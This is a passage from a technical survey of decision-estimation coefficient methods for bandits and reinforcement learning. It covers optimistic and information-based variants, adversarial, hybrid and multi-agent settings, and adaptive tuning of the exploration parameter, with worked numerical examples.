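Reg ≤ T · o-dec_γ(𝓜) + γ · OptEst,

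where o-dec_γ(𝓜) is the largest value over all distributions μ.

### Where the exploration comes from

In ordinary E2D, the learner explores because the distance term favors decisions that help distinguish the estimated model from alternatives. In the optimistic version, the estimator drives much of the exploration. If the oracle returns a single reward function f̂ for a bandit, choosing the greedy arm is enough to keep the objective small. If f̂ overvalues that arm by x, the objective is x − γx², which is at most 1/(4γ) for every x. The same calculation for a single Q and its greedy policy gives H/(4γ), because the expected residuals along that policy sum to the amount by which Q overvalues it.

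In the two-armed example where greedy play fails, the estimated optimal value is 1/2 and the true one is 3/4. The ordinary estimation error is zero, but the optimistic error is 1/(4γ) per round. The regret bound multiplies this error by γ, so it contributes 1/4 per round, which equals the learner's loss. An oracle with a small optimistic error cannot return this estimate forever.

The oracle has to randomize for a related reason. In the three-treatment class, the best treatment has recovery probability 0.75 in every model. An equal mixture of M₁ and M₂ gives the first two treatments a recovery probability of 0.625, so its optimal value is too low by 0.125. Drawing M₁ or M₂ at random keeps the optimal value at 0.75.

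### The feel-good posterior

The estimator follows Tong Zhang's *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Posterior sampling normally weights each reward function by how well it fits the past rewards. Zhang adds a reward for high predictions. In each round, the loss of a function f is

η · ( f(x, a) − r )² − λ · min{ b, maxₐ′ f(x, a′) },

where b caps the bonus, and the weight of f is proportional to e raised to minus its total loss. Setting λ = 0 gives standard posterior sampling, which Zhang shows can be too reluctant to choose optimistic models. The bonus plays a role like that of the upper confidence bound in UCB.

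Suppose there are two candidate functions for the two-armed bandit, one with means 1/2 and 0 and the other with means 1/2 and 3/4, and let η = 4 and λ = 0.05. After a trial of arm 2 that pays 0, the second function's weight is about a tenth of the first one's. Playing arm 1 does not change the difference in fit, but each round adds 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to the second function's advantage in the bonus, so the two functions have equal weight after about 180 rounds. If arm 2's mean is 0, one more trial of it cancels another 180 rounds of bonus. If its mean is 3/4, further trials soon confirm the second function.

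For squared reward error and a finite class 𝓕, Zhang's estimator has an expected optimistic error of order

log |𝓕| + √(T · log |𝓕|)/γ.

The second term comes from the bonus. The regret bound multiplies it by γ, so it adds only √(T · log |𝓕|) to the regret for any γ. With A actions, posterior sampling keeps the optimistic DEC at order A/γ, and the total regret is of order √(A · T · log |𝓕|), the best possible rate for contextual bandits.

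But posterior sampling isn't always a good solution to the optimistic game. Foster and colleagues construct a process in which one initial action leads into a binary tree with a single rewarding leaf. Another leads to a state that identifies this leaf but gives no reward. Like the revealing decision in the earlier bandit, this state is never visited by the best policy for any model, so posterior sampling never visits it either. The feel-good bonus doesn't help, because every model has the same optimal value of 1. With 42 steps, the tree has about a trillion leaves, and posterior sampling has to try them one by one. The optimistic DEC, however, is at most 1/γ, which gives optimistic E2D a regret bound of order √(T · log S) for S states, or about 5,400 over a million episodes, ignoring constants.

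### When optimism helps

Optimism brings no statistical advantage for squared Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues show that, with this distance, the ordinary and optimistic DECs differ by at most constant factors in γ and an additive term of order 1/γ. From the proof, one can see which error measures do benefit from optimism.

First, suppose that D controls differences in mean reward, so that ( f_M̄(π) − f_M(π) )² is at most L² · D^π(M̄ ‖ M) for some constant L. One can then replace f_M(π) in the optimistic game by f_M̄(π), at a cost of half of the distance term and an extra L²/(2γ). What remains is the regret of π under the estimate M̄, minus a multiple of D^π(M̄ ‖ M). The minimax theorem allows the two models to exchange roles, since the bound has to hold for the worst distribution over each of them. After the exchange, the regret belongs to the adversary's model, as in ordinary E2D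 with randomized estimates, but the distance term is D^π(M ‖ M̄). **The optimistic DEC is therefore roughly the ordinary randomized DEC with the arguments of the error measure swapped.**

Swapping the measure's arguments changes nothing if the measure is symmetric. For squared reward error and squared Hellinger distance, randomizing the estimates gains at most a constant factor in γ.

The squared Bellman residual is asymmetric: the original order tests the estimated value function on real trajectories, while the swapped order tests the true value function on trajectories from an estimated model. A learner that estimates only values has neither the true value function nor an estimated model, and Foster and colleagues know of no algorithm that keeps the swapped error small without a model. With optimism, the learner gets the smaller DEC of the swapped measure while the oracle uses the original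 one. For the 20-step lock, the optimistic DEC is at most about 20/γ, or 0.0002 at γ = 100,000, compared with 0.9 for the ordinary DEC.

### Regret for bilinear classes

In a bilinear class of dimension d, whose residuals depend on only d directions, the optimistic DEC is of order Hd/γ if the learner can test each value function with data from that function's greedy policy. If the learner has to take exploratory actions to collect the data, the bound is of order √(H²d/γ).

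Estimation is harder than in a contextual bandit because D^π(Q ‖ M) squares the expected residual, and squaring a single sample gives a biased estimate of this. For example, a residual that is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability has mean zero, but its square is always 0.25. The learner therefore plays the same distribution over policies for a batch of n episodes and squares the average residual, which reduces the bias in the example from 0.25 to 0.25/n. The oracle adds up these squares over all batches, subtracts a bonus proportional to the estimated optimal value, and uses the total as the loss that sets the exponential weight of each Q.

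Larger batches give more accurate tests but fewer updates. With n = √T, which means 1,000 batches of 1,000 episodes for a million episodes, Foster and colleagues obtain regret of order

H · L · √(d · log(|𝓠|TH/δ)) · T^(3/4)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where L now bounds the size of the function that the learner averages. When the learner needs exploratory actions, the regret grows like T^(5/6). These were the first bounds for E2D that depend on the number of value functions instead of the number of models. They were not the best known rates, since older algorithms based on optimism achieve T^(2/3) in both cases.

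### Bellman completeness

The rate improves under a stronger assumption about 𝓠. For any candidate Q_{h+1}, define its *Bellman backup* as the function

(s, a) ↦ E[ r_h + max_a′ Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a′) ],

where the expectation is over the true reward and next state after taking action a in state s. The class satisfies *Bellman completeness* if, for every candidate at step h + 1, the backup is among the candidates at step h. Realizability requires this only for the true value function. A larger class can make realizability more plausible and still violate completeness, because every added function needs its backup in the class too. In a low-rank process with known features, the backup of any function is linear in the features, so a sufficiently rich class of linear functions is complete.

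Completeness lets the learner separate error from noise without large batches. The average squared residual of Q equals its squared distance from the backup plus the variance of the target r_h + max_a′ Q_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a′). The backup's own residual has only the variance, and completeness ensures that the backup is in the class, so the learner can fit candidates to the same targets and subtract the loss of the best fit. Foster and colleagues do this with two layers of exponential weights, adapted from an earlier posterior-sampling algorithm by Agarwal and Zhang. The inner layer fits the backup of each Q, and the outer layer compares the Qs and adds the bonus for high values. Batches of H episodes are enough, and the regret falls to order T^(2/3) when the learner doesn't need exploratory actions. Older optimistic algorithms achieve regret of order √T under similar conditions.

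### Exploring by information alone

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, remove the optimism again. Their method sorts the models into groups that share the same optimal value function, and hence the same optimal policy. The learner keeps a distribution ρ over groups. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution ν over models, and the objective is

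E[ V(M) − f_M(π) − γ · KL( ν(· | π, o), ρ ) − γ · D^π(G ‖ M) ].

Here M is drawn from ν, π from the learner's distribution p, the observation o from M(π), and the group G from ρ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ν(· | π, o) is the posterior over groups given π and o, with ν as the prior. Liu and colleagues call the minimax value *Dig-DEC*, short for dual information gain DEC, because both penalties measure information. They write η for 1/γ.

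The first term is again the optimal value under the adversary's model, as in the original DEC. With the Bellman residual as the only penalty, this choice led to the exponential lower bound for the lock. The KL term prevents this, and its average splits into two pieces:

KL(ν, ρ) + E[ KL( ν(· | π, o), ν ) ].

The piece KL(ν, ρ) penalizes an adversary whose distribution over groups is far from the learner's. Optimal values lie between 0 and 1, so the average optimal value under ν can exceed the average under ρ by at most γ · KL(ν, ρ) + 1/γ. Replacing V(M) by the estimated optimal value therefore costs at most 1/γ once this penalty is included. Dropping the other piece can only raise the objective, and what is left is the optimistic game. Hence

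Dig-DEC ≤ optimistic DEC + 1/γ

for the same measure D. The extra 1/γ does not change the rates for the classes considered here.

The other piece is the expected information that the observation gives about the group. It can make Dig-DEC much smaller than the optimistic DEC, because Bellman residuals and squared reward errors compare only averages. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with three arms and two models. Arms 1 and 2 give rewards of 0 or 1, with means 1/2 − Δ and 1/2 + Δ in one model and the reverse in the other, where Δ = 1/(16√T). Arm 3's reward is 0 or a tiny amount ε with equal probability in one model, and always ε/2 in the other.

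Since arm 3 has the same mean in both models, its squared reward error is zero. Optimistic E2D never plays it and has regret of order √T from trying to distinguish the first two arms. The new algorithm plays arm 3 in the first round, identifies the model and plays the best arm from then on, so its total regret is below 1. The absolute difference is modest, because playing the worse of the first two arms for a million rounds gives a regret of only 125. Squared Hellinger distance would also detect the difference between the models at arm 3. The example therefore shows a weakness of error measures based on averages. The KL term fixes this weakness without bringing back the difficulty of estimating a full model.

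Both value-based methods still search over the model class when they solve the minimax problem. As Liu and colleagues point out, "model-free" here means only that the regret bound does not depend on the number of models.

### Better estimates from the same data

The new paper also improves the powers of T in the regret bounds, mainly through better estimators. For bilinear classes without completeness, Liu and colleagues split each batch in half, average the residuals in each half and multiply the two averages. The halves are independent given the policy, so the expected product is the square of the mean residual, whereas squaring one average adds a bias. Batches of T^(1/3) episodes are then enough. For a million episodes, that means batches of 100 instead of 1,000. The estimation error is of order T^(1/3), and balancing T/γ against γ · T^(1/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3).

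Under completeness, a redesigned two-layer method needs no batches and keeps the estimation error at order log² N, where N is the number of groups. The regret is then of order H · √(dT) · log N. The same bound also holds for problems with bounded coverability, where d is the coverability.

| Setting | Optimistic E2D | Dig-DEC | Older optimistic algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, no exploratory actions | T^(3/4) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
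| Bilinear, exploratory actions | T^(5/6) | T^(7/9) | T^(2/3) |
| Bilinear and complete, no exploratory actions | T^(2/3) | √T | √T |

Over a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Dig-DEC is the first DEC-based method to match the older algorithms under completeness, but it still does worse in the second row, at about 46,000 compared with their 10,000.

### Fixed transitions and adversarial rewards

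Removing optimism matters most when the rewards change. In a *hybrid* process, the transition probabilities stay fixed, but an adversary chooses a new reward function before every episode. For example, a delivery robot might travel the same streets each day while the value of each delivery changes. The learner competes with the best single policy for the whole sequence of rewards.

An optimistic estimator uses the reward that each candidate predicts, which here requires an explicit estimate of the current reward function, but the learner observes rewards only along its own trajectory. An earlier algorithm by the same authors avoided this problem by assuming that the learner sees the full reward function after each episode. Dig-DEC has no bonus for high values, so it needs only the observed rewards.

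It does require the rewards to be linear in d known features of the state and action. The learner can then treat each feature as a separate reward function and check the Bellman residuals for each one. These checks depend only on the fixed transitions, not on the adversary's rewards. If a candidate correctly predicts the total of every feature for a policy, it also gives the right value for any reward function the adversary can choose.

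With these features, Liu and colleagues prove the first regret bounds that grow more slowly than T for value-based learning in hybrid bilinear classes when the learner sees only the rewards it collects. The rate is T^(5/6), or T^(13/15) if the learner needs exploratory actions. Completeness improves these rates to T^(3/4) and T^(4/5), respectively, and the T^(3/4) rate also holds for complete problems with bounded coverability. Over a million episodes, the four rates range from about 32,000 to 158,000, before factors for the horizon, the features and the number of groups. Because the groups now distinguish policies as well as value functions, the bounds also depend on the logarithm of the number of policies.

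A learner that models the transitions can achieve regret that grows more slowly with T. An earlier model-based method has regret of order √T, or T^(2/3) with exploratory actions, and allows general reward functions, but its bound includes the logarithm of the number of transition models. The value-based method also handles unknown features poorly, because in low-rank processes where the learner has to discover the reward features, the logarithm of the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of candidate feature maps. A 2024 algorithm that first explores without rewards to learn the features has a bound that depends only on the logarithm of that number.

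## Adversarial environments, pure exploration and several agents

In a hybrid process the rewards vary, but the transitions stay fixed. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, study a harder setting in which everything may vary. In round t, the environment picks any model Mₜ from the class 𝓜, possibly in response to the learner's earlier decisions, and the reward and observation come from Mₜ(πₜ). Write fₜ(π) for the mean reward of π under Mₜ. Regret compares the learner with the best single decision in hindsight:

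Reg = max over π* of Σₜ E[ fₜ(π*) − fₜ(πₜ) ].

The E2D proof fails at the estimation oracle, whose guarantee relies on one true model that predicts well in every round. Suppose the environment tosses a coin in each round to choose between M₁ and M₂ from the three-treatment class. Treatment 1 then has a recovery probability of either 3/4 or 1/2, and any estimate of it made before the toss has an average squared Hellinger error of at least 0.017. The same bound holds for treatment 2. If the learner keeps playing these two treatments, Est reaches at least 170 over 10,000 rounds, whereas it is at most log 3 ≈ 1.1 when the model is fixed.

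### Exploration by optimization

Regret in hindsight depends only on each decision's total reward, so the learner can estimate those totals without estimating the model. EXP3, the classic algorithm for adversarial bandits, credits the chosen arm with its reward divided by the probability of choosing it, and all other arms with zero. An arm played with probability 0.1 is credited with ten times its reward in about one round out of ten, so the estimate is right on average. But trying one web page layout gives EXP3 no information about the other million, so its guarantee gets worse as the number of decisions grows.

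Exploration by optimization, a technique from Lattimore and Szepesvári, searches for a better estimator in every round. Foster and colleagues adapt it to general model classes. Their algorithm, ExO⁺, repeats four steps:

1. The learner computes exponential weights qₜ(π), proportional to e raised to η times the sum of the past estimates f̂ₛ(π).
2. It solves a minimax problem for a distribution pₜ and a scoring function gₜ(π′; π, z). This function sets the credit that decision π′ receives when the learner plays π and observes z.
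3. It draws πₜ from pₜ and observes zₜ, the reward and observation together.
4. It sets f̂ₜ(π′) = gₜ(π′; πₜ, zₜ)/pₜ(πₜ) for every decision π′.

In the minimax problem, the adversary picks a model M and a comparison decision π*, and the objective is

E[ f_M(π*) − f_M(π) ] + (1/η) · E[ exp( η · ( f̂(π′) − f̂(π*) ) ) − 1 ],

with π drawn from p, z from M(π) and π′ from q. The second term is large when the estimates overrate decisions that already have a high weight, or underrate π*.

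We can bound expected regret against a fixed π* as follows. Let Xₜ be the logarithm of the average of exp( η · ( f̂ₜ(π′) − f̂ₜ(π*) ) ) over π′ drawn from qₜ. The weights telescope as in the aggregating algorithm, so the Xₜ sum to at least −log |Π|. Since eˣ − 1 ≥ x, the second terms of the objective sum to at least −log |Π|/η in expectation. The objective is at most the value of the game in each round, so expected regret is at most T times that value plus log |Π|/η.

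The value of the game turns out to be nearly a DEC. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that it lies between the DEC of the convex hull co(𝓜) at 1/(4η) and the DEC of co(𝓜) at 1/(8η). With γ = 1/(8η), they obtain

Reg ≤ T · dec_γ(co(𝓜)) + 16γ · log(|Π|/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the environment reacts to the learner.

The logarithm of the number of decisions replaces the estimation error, so the size of the model class no longer matters. In exchange, the adversary in the DEC may choose a mixture of models, whereas in E2D only the reference model could be a mixture.

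A fixed environment is a special case of an adversarial one, so ExO⁺ provides the explicit algorithm missing from the 2021 paper. There, Foster and colleagues had to reverse the order of play to show that a learner without a prior can match the Bayesian bound. With constants included and δ = 0.01, the new regret bound is about 1,350 for 3 unrelated arms and 10,000 rounds. Running time and memory grow in proportion to the number of decisions, so the algorithm is impractical for large decision spaces.

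### What mixtures cost

An environment that draws each Mₜ independently from the same distribution over 𝓜 is indistinguishable from one fixed mixture of those models. A learner that can handle every changing environment must therefore also handle every mixture. This requirement makes the problem no harder for bandits with unrelated arms, or for linear or convex bandits with arbitrary reward noise, but it can make reinforcement learning far harder.

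In a variant of the earlier 20-step combination lock, the learner cannot directly see whether it has reached the dead end. After each action it sees a label, either red or blue. One color marks the correct path and the other the dead end, and a secret bit for each step determines which is which.

If the code and the labels never change, the lock is easy. There are 78 combinations of step, label and action, each with a fixed outcome, so the learner can try all of them within 78 episodes.

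Now suppose the environment keeps the code but redraws the secret bits before every episode. The labels become coin flips unrelated to the learner's progress, so a failed episode rules out only one of about a million codes. If the code is random, finding it takes more than 500,000 episodes on average, even though one fixed policy opens the lock in every episode. If the reference model is an equal mixture of all codes and labels, the minimax problem has the same value as for the lock without a visible trajectory.

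For tabular processes in general, *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* gives a lower bound of

A^min{S−1, H} / (24γ)

on the DEC of the mixtures once γ is large enough. With 21 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, the numerator is about a million. The ordinary DEC is only polynomial in S, A and H, divided by γ.

### Environments that change in part

Some environments are neither fixed nor fully adversarial, and the learner can limit its regret in them by tracking whatever stays the same. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, sort pairs of a model and a comparison policy into groups. The environment fixes one group at the start and may then switch arbitrarily among the models in that group.

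In each round, the learner solves a simpler version of the Dig-DEC problem, with the Kullback–Leibler term as the only penalty. After the observation, it updates the adversary's distribution ν by Bayes' rule, keeps the resulting posterior over groups as its new ρ and discards everything else. Its regret is at most

γ · log(number of groups) + T · (value of the game),

and the value is at most a DEC in which models mix only within a group. Finer groups therefore allow less mixing but cost more to estimate.

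| Environment | Stays fixed | Estimation cost | The adversary can mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | the whole model | log \|𝓜\| | nothing |
| Hybrid | the transitions | log(\|𝓟\| · \|Π\|) | reward functions |
| Adversarial | nothing | log \|Π\| | all models |

Here 𝓟 is the set of candidate transition models. With 1,000 of them and 2⁵⁰ policies, the estimation term in the hybrid case is about 42. If the set of reward functions is convex, mixing them makes exploration essentially no harder. In the lock, fixed transitions would stop the environment from redrawing the labels.

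*Decision Making in Changing Environments* develops a closely related theory, in which the environment first fixes a set of permitted models and then picks each Mₜ from this set. The theory applies, for example, to contaminated data, where with probability β the environment replaces the true outcome with one it chooses. The distance term then becomes the smallest squared Hellinger distance that such replacements can produce. If β = 1/3 and the environment always substitutes tails, a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads appears to land heads with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Its distance from a fair coin is then zero, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

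The same theory covers *local differential privacy*, where a channel randomizes each person's data before the learner sees them. A channel has privacy level α if changing the input never changes the probability of any output by more than a factor of e^α. For instance, a channel that passes on a yes-or-no answer with probability 0.525 and reverses it otherwise has α = 0.1. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/α², so halving α quadruples the number of rounds. For linear contextual bandits, the paper settled an open problem by deriving a regret bound of order √T under local privacy, even when the environment chooses the contexts.

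### When only the final decision counts

The organizers of a trial may care only about the treatment they recommend at the end. This goal is called *PAC learning*, short for probably approximately correct. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, give the learner two distributions for it, p_exp for collecting data and p_out for the recommendation. The minimax value becomes the *explorative DEC*:

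edec_γ = min over p_exp and p_out, max over M, of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π_out) ] − γ · E[ D²( M(π_exp), M̄(π_exp) ) ],

with π_out drawn from p_out, π_exp from p_exp and M̄ from the oracle's distribution over models. The learner plays a draw from p_exp in each round and finally recommends the average of all its p_out distributions. The E2D proof carries over after dividing by T, and the recommendation falls short of the best decision by at most

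edec_γ + 10γ · log(|𝓜|/δ)/T

with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the game with the revealing decision, a learner that wants low regret plays it only about 1% of the time. A learner that only needs a final recommendation can play it in every round and then recommend the best arm under the model with the highest weight. If the true model is an alternative with a lower weight, that weight is at most 1/2, so the average squared Hellinger distance is at least 1. Once γ reaches 0.2, the penalty cancels the possible loss of Δ = 0.2, and the value is at most zero. With 1,000 arms and δ = 0.01, the recommendation falls short by at most 23/T.

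A learner that cares about regret can imitate this by exploring with probability α. Chen and colleagues show that

dec_γ ≤ α + (1 − α) · edec_γ′, where γ′ = γα/(1 − α).

If the explorative DEC is d/γ, the best α gives a DEC of order √(d/γ) and regret of order T^(2/3). Regret worsens in the same way for bilinear classes that need exploratory actions. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes order 1/ε³ episodes through such a regret bound, but order 1/ε² with the explorative version. For ε = 0.01, that is a million episodes compared with 10,000, ignoring other factors. The explorative version also doesn't require the designer to specify the exploratory actions, because the minimax problem determines p_exp.

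### Tempered aggregation

Chen and colleagues use one oracle, *tempered aggregation*, for all their goals. It differs from Vovk's aggregating algorithm mainly in that it reacts less strongly to data. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the outcome, raised to a power below 1/2, such as 1/3. It also returns the weights as a distribution over models instead of merging the models into a mixture.

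A calculation with the power 1/2 shows why the smaller power helps. When the outcome y comes from M*, the ratio M(y)/M*(y) has an expected value of 1 if M* allows every outcome that M does, however wrong M is. Ordinary likelihoods therefore do not lower a wrong model's expected weight relative to the truth. The square root of the ratio, however, has expected value

Σ_y √( M(y) · M*(y) ) = 1 − D²(M, M*)/2.

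Let Z be the total weight of all models divided by the weight of M*. It starts at |𝓜| and cannot fall below 1, because M* is one of the models. In expectation, each round multiplies Z by 1 minus half the average squared Hellinger error of a model drawn in proportion to the weights. Taking logarithms and summing over rounds bounds the expected total error by 2 log |𝓜|, which is 13.8 for 1,000 models.

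This bound applies to the models the oracle draws, whereas Vovk's guarantee applies only to their mixture. By convexity, a mixture's error is never larger than the average error of its members, so the new guarantee is stronger. In reinforcement learning, every model the oracle draws is also a proper Markov decision process. Chen and colleagues handle rewards separately, using the squared error of the mean rewards, so the learner need not estimate the noise. For ordinary regret, they obtain the bound T · dec_γ + 10γ · log(|𝓜|/δ), where dec_γ is the DEC for randomized estimates from the class.

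They wanted to avoid the DEC with mixtures as reference models because they saw no clear way to bound it, even in the tabular case. The versions with and without mixtures are nearly equivalent for squared Hellinger distance, so avoiding mixtures helps the analysis more than it improves the rate.

### Unknown rewards and preferences

A robot may have to explore a city before anyone tells it what to deliver. In *reward-free learning*, the learner collects trajectories without rewards and must afterwards produce a good policy for any reward function R in a set 𝓡. Chen and colleagues express this through the order of moves:

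1. The learner picks p_exp.
2. The adversary picks the reward function R.
3. The learner picks p_out, knowing R.
4. The adversary picks the transition model P.

The objective is again the shortfall of p_out minus γ times the squared Hellinger distance under p_exp. Once the learner receives a reward function, it uses its stored estimates to solve for p_out in each round and averages the results. If the value of the game is d/γ, order d · log |𝓟|/ε² episodes are enough for a shortfall of ε on every reward function at once. This bound does not depend separately on the number of reward functions.

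Another variant requires the estimated model to be accurate under every policy, including those the learner never played. Chen and colleagues use this variant to find equilibria in Markov games, where several players act in a shared process.

In *preference-based learning*, the learner runs two policies and a person reports which trajectory is better. The protocol can treat this comparison as part of the observation. For example, a model might predict a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62 that the person prefers a trajectory with total reward 0.8 to one with total reward 0.3. The distance term then measures errors in such predictions, while the learner is still judged by rewards it never observes. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* credits Chen and colleagues with extending the DEC framework to preference-based learning as well.

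### Several agents

With several agents, the best decision for one depends on what the others do, so the natural goal is an equilibrium. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, consider a central algorithm that controls K agents while it learns an unknown game. In each round it picks a joint decision and observes every agent's reward. At the end it outputs one joint decision π, and its error is

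h(π) = Σₖ (the most that agent k could gain by deviating from π alone).

This is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The possible deviations determine the kind of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses its strategy independently. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, the agents may coordinate through a shared random draw, and no agent can gain on average by committing to a fixed action before the draw.

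The *multi-agent DEC* replaces the shortfall with h(π), uses separate distributions for exploration and output, and puts a hard limit on the distance instead of a penalty. It gives upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds, but they can be far apart. For two players with A₁ and A₂ actions, the general lower bound for reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium within ε is of order (A₁ + A₂)/ε, while the number of rounds actually needed is of order (A₁ + A₂)/ε². With 10 actions each and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the lower bound is 2,000 rounds, while 200,000 are needed.

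No refinement of the DEC can close this gap in general. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of two-player zero-sum games with matching reward functions and pairwise Hellinger distances between models. An algorithm can solve every game in one class in about 1/ε rounds, but the other class requires about 1/ε². Any measure of difficulty based only on rewards and these distances therefore has the same value for both classes.

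The reason is a link to partial monitoring, where the learner does not observe its own reward. An agent in a game sees what it earned, but its incentive to deviate depends on what it would have earned from other actions. Finding an equilibrium is therefore a single-agent problem with the hidden reward −h(π). Foster and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every single-agent problem with hidden rewards can be turned into a two-player zero-sum game of almost the same difficulty. The players of that game observe their rewards, but the game is so large that they take too long to find informative rewards. A sharper general theory of games would therefore require a sharper theory of partial monitoring.

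This difficulty does not arise for a single agent that observes its rewards, because two models that produce nearly the same data at a decision must also assign that decision nearly the same mean reward.

The exploration problem for Nash equilibria still splits into single-agent problems. Agent k's problem uses a class of models in which the other agents' strategies are part of the unknown environment. Foster and colleagues prove that the multi-agent DEC, in its penalty form, is at most the sum of these K single-agent DECs, each taken at γ/K. If the other agents' strategies were known, agent k could play its own minimax solution, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that all agents can do so at once. For five agents with 10 actions each, the sum gives a bound of order 250/γ, although there are 100,000 joint actions.

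Estimation is harder to split among the agents. For K agents with A actions each, the logarithm of the class size is of order A^K, or 100,000 in the same example. For coarse correlated equilibria, an adaptation of exploration by optimization replaces this logarithm with that of the number of deviations available to one agent, here about log 10 ≈ 2.3. The error after T rounds is then of order √(A/T) times a polynomial in K. As in the adversarial setting, the bound involves the DEC of all mixtures of models. These mixtures don't loosen the bound in a game with a single simultaneous move, but they prevent it from being tight for Markov games in general.

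## Setting the exploration parameter and computing the rule

To run E2D, a user needs a value for γ and a way to solve the minimax problem in every round. If the DEC is at most C/γ, the regret bound is smallest when γ = √(C · T/Est). To use this value, the user must know before the first round the constant C, the number of rounds T and a limit Est on the estimation error.

A moderate error in γ increases the bound only modestly. If γ is off from its best value by a factor of k in either direction, the bound C · T/γ + γ · Est grows by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2. In the earlier example with C = 3, Est = 10 and T = 10,000, the best γ is about 55 and gives a bound of about 1,095. A user who planned for 1,000 rounds would set γ to about 17, and one who planned for 100,000 would set it to about 173. Either choice gives a bound of about 1,905 over the actual 10,000 rounds.

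If γ is too small, the learner keeps exploring long after it has learned enough. In the earlier three-arm example with γ = 10, inverse gap weighting loses 0.066 per round even when its estimates are correct, or 6,600 over 100,000 rounds. If γ is too large, the learner is almost greedy. In the two-armed example where the better arm fails on its first trial, a learner with γ = 10,000 retries that arm only about once in 10,000 rounds and loses 1/4 per round in the meantime.

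If the horizon T is unknown but Est has a known bound B, it is enough to let γ grow as γₜ = √(C · t/B). The DEC terms then sum to at most 2√(C · B · T). Since γₜ never decreases, the estimation terms add at most γ_T · B = √(C · B · T). The total is at most 3√(C · B · T), compared with 2√(C · B · T) when T is known.

The constant C is more of a problem because proofs often give a value far above the true one, such as 95 · H³SA for tabular reinforcement learning. C also covers the worst possible estimate instead of the current one.

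### Anytime-E2D

Kirschner, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization*, have the algorithm choose γ as it goes. The user of their Anytime-E2D supplies a *confidence radius* εₜ, which says how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth at the decisions the learner plays. In each round the learner solves

min over p, max over ν, of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) ] subject to E[ KL( M(π), M̂ₜ(π) ) ] ≤ εₜ²,

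with π drawn from p and M from ν. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kirschner and colleagues use mostly for convenience.

The adversary now picks a probability distribution ν over models, and only the average divergence has to stay below εₜ². It could, for example, choose the estimate itself with probability 0.9 and a model with a divergence of 10εₜ² with probability 0.1. Because of this averaging, the value of the problem equals

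min over γ ≥ 0 of [ dec_γ(𝓜, M̂ₜ) + γ · εₜ² ],

where the DEC also uses the KL divergence. Solving the new problem therefore amounts to choosing the best γ for the current estimate and radius. (Foster, Golowich and Han's version limits the divergence of every model separately. Its value is never larger and sometimes smaller, but their algorithm needs separate exploration phases and a refinement procedure.)

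For three unrelated arms with squared reward error, the exact DEC is 0.5/γ. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, a natural radius is εₜ² = 6.9/t. The sum 0.5/γ + 6.9γ/t is smallest at γ ≈ √(t/13.8), which is about 2.7 in round 100 and 27 in round 10,000. A γ of 27 is also the best fixed choice for a run of 10,000 rounds. Here γ depends only on t, but in other problems it also depends on the estimate.

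To derive the guarantee, let vₜ be the value of the problem in round t, γₜ the minimizing γ and errₜ the estimation error. The usual E2D argument bounds the round's regret by

vₜ + γₜ · ( errₜ − εₜ² ).

The DEC is never negative when the estimate belongs to the class, because the adversary can pick the estimate itself. Hence γₜ · εₜ² is at most vₜ. Dropping the negative term and replacing γₜ by vₜ/εₜ² leaves (vₜ/εₜ²) · ( εₜ² + errₜ ), and summing over the rounds gives

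Reg ≤ max over t of (vₜ/εₜ²) · ( Σₜ εₜ² + Est ).

For a finite class, Kirschner and colleagues set εₜ² = log |𝓜|/t, which doesn't require knowing T or C. When the DEC is at most C/γ, the resulting regret bound is larger than that of a perfectly tuned γ by a factor of order log T. The user still needs a bound on how fast the oracle's error grows, but such bounds are known for standard oracles.

### Linear feedback

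The adversary's problem has a simple solution when every weight vector in d dimensions is a possible model and observations are linear in the weights. Let φ(π) be the features of decision π, and let V(p) be a matrix that describes how much the observations under p reveal about each direction. In an ordinary linear bandit, V(p) is the average of φ(π)φ(π)ᵀ. For a fixed γ, the learner then minimizes over p the largest value, over all decisions b, of

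f̂(b) − E[ f̂(π) ] + φ(b)ᵀ V(p)⁻¹ φ(b)/(4γ).

This version uses the learner's reward under the estimate instead of the adversary's model, which changes the value of the constrained problem by at most εₜ. The objective is convex in p, so standard solvers apply, and regularized least squares can serve as the oracle.

With εₜ² = d/t, the regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound d/(4γ) on the DEC also suggests the explicit schedule γₜ = √t/2. (The paper prints t/4, which is the square of the value that minimizes its bound.)

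Choosing γ during the run helps most when some decisions reveal more than their own reward. Suppose one poor decision gives a noisy reading of the reward of every decision. Kirschner and colleagues show that Anytime-E2D then has regret of order

min{ d√T, d^(1/3) · T^(2/3) }.

The second rate is lower when T is below d⁴. With 30 dimensions and 1,000 rounds, the two rates are about 949 and 311. E2D with a fixed γ can achieve either rate, but the user has to choose which one in advance.

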